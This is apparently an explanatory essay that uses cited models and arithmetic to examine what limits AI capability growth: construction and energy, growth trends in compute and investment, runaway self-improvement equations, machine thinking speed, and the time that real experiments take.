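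Construction could hold AI back sooner than the climate does. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, points out that power stations, cooling systems and data centres take years to build, however fast the software improves. In his model, superintelligence needs 100 times the computing capacity of human-level AI, and capacity grows by 28% a year. In one scenario the software for superintelligence is ready 12 years after the software for human-level AI:

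- If builders begin that period with eight times the capacity that human-level AI needs, they stay ahead of the software and cause no delay.
- If they begin with twice the capacity, they need almost 16 years to catch up, so superintelligence arrives nearly four years late.

Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and the delay depends heavily on them. At 28% growth a year, a hundredfold increase in capacity takes 18 years. At the recent growth rate for AI hardware, about 3.75-fold a year, it takes three and a half years.

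That recent rate will be hard to sustain. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* criticises the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner for imagining computing clusters that draw 100 gigawatts, about 3% of the world's electricity, and robot factories that spread across the Nevada desert. Expanding production of one advanced product requires expanding production of everything that goes into it, and people have to plan, approve and carry out much of that work. This is a good reason to expect slower growth, but it doesn't imply any particular maximum.

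### How long tenfold growth could last

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year by multiplying three trends from the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, growth of 20 orders of magnitude would take 20 years.

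The three trends would reach their limits at different times. The table compares each trend with how much further it could grow on Earth, according to Davidson and colleagues. The comparison assumes that AI's energy use grows as fast as investment, and that chips become more efficient as fast as they become cheaper.

| Trend | Growth per year | Room (orders of magnitude) | Years until it runs out |
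|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2.5 times | 5 | 13 |
| Chips, present type | 1.5 times | 2 | 11 |
| Chips, up to the Landauer limit | 1.5 times | 6 | 34 |
| Algorithms | 3 times | 12 | 25 |

Money would probably run out before energy. If investment began at half a trillion dollars a year and multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would exceed the entire world economy, about $120 trillion, in six years. By then, effective compute would have grown by six orders of magnitude. If investment then stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would grow more slowly, multiplying by 4.5 each year. Another 14 orders of magnitude would take 21 more years, for a total of 20 orders of magnitude in 27 years.

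Current growth trends might not continue. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips on the Moore's law trend takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. AI systems that could do the research would help, because if effective compute grew tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many of them after about 15 months. But developers could still run short of good training data, and larger machines spend more of their time moving data between chips.

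A forecast on LessWrong, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, predicts that growth will slow after 2028. On a logarithmic scale, the step from the best models of 2028 to those of 2031 would be about two-thirds the size of the step from 2026 to 2028. It would also take three years instead of two, so the yearly rate would fall to less than half of what it was. According to the forecast, a sudden advance in algorithms could change this.

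Faster growth is possible too, if AI speeds up its own development. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, study when such a process would run away. In the simplest case, capability I grows as

dI/dt = aI^p,

where a and p are constants. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite after a finite time. With p = 2, a = 0.1 per year and a starting capability of 1, it reaches 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 years and infinity after ten.

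Jafari and colleagues prove that limits on power, cooling or bandwidth can rule out infinite capability. The result leaves open how far capability can grow, because a limit rules out infinity whether it stops growth at twice the present level or 20 orders of magnitude higher.

### Thinking 10,000 times faster

More effective compute can mean more copies of a system, faster ones or larger ones. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that people lack and that grow as computers improve. Developers can copy a trained system with everything it remembers, and copies can pass on what they learn directly, without explaining it in words. Developers can also pause a system, move it to better hardware and run it faster. Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analog hardware might use less energy than digital hardware, and the researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form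 deep, general ideas because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might not need to form such ideas.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates how much faster than a person a machine could think. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while a neuron fires at most about 100 times. Even if reproducing one firing took 1,000 sequential transistor steps, a machine using hardware that existed in 2025 could think 10^9 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000 times faster than a person, doing a year's thinking in 53 minutes.

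This argument covers the order of the steps but not how many must happen at once. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, running it 10,000 times faster would take 10^19 FLOP per second. About 4,400 B200 chips could supply that at peak speed, using 4.4 megawatts. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP per second, the machine would need 440,000 chips.

The chips would also have to exchange messages faster, because the hundredth of a second between two firings would shrink to a millionth. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so physics allows it, but messages between chips in present data centres often take longer. Dettmers's point about moving data applies here, and the delays might reduce the speed-up considerably. Yudkowsky and Soares also leave out the steps a neuron needs to "decide" whether to fire, though they would be surprised if those took many more than 1,000. Their calculation makes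 a large speed advantage plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to write the program.

### Experiments that take real time

On many practical problems, extra computing power would help less than extra information about the world, and collecting that information takes time.

A cell culture that takes a week to grow will take a week however fast the researcher thinks. To a system that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, the wait would be like 190 years. If a research project takes five years of thinking and five years of experiments, making the thinking 10,000 times faster shortens the project from ten years to five years and a few hours. In general, if a fraction s of the work cannot go faster, the whole project can speed up by a factor of at most 1/s.

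The same limit slows any attempt by AI to improve its own hardware, because someone has to build and test each new chip. Software research depends less on the physical world, but training a large experimental model can still take weeks.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry, the "abstraction barrier". Present AI systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, argues that computation alone cannot produce fundamentally new ones. The group imagines a model trained on a vast amount of text that contains only science from before Newton, and thinks it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but a person who had read only those books would almost certainly fail too. Developing general relativity took many people more than two centuries, with the help of new instruments and measurements.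 If the barrier is real, a single system might stay near the human level at forming new concepts, while large groups of systems go further.

Simulations can replace some experiments, and a laboratory can run others at the same time. A more capable researcher can also learn more from each experiment. Suppose a disease has 1,000 equally likely explanations and each experiment takes a month. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 42 years on average. Someone who could design experiments that each ruled out half of the remaining explanations would need ten months.
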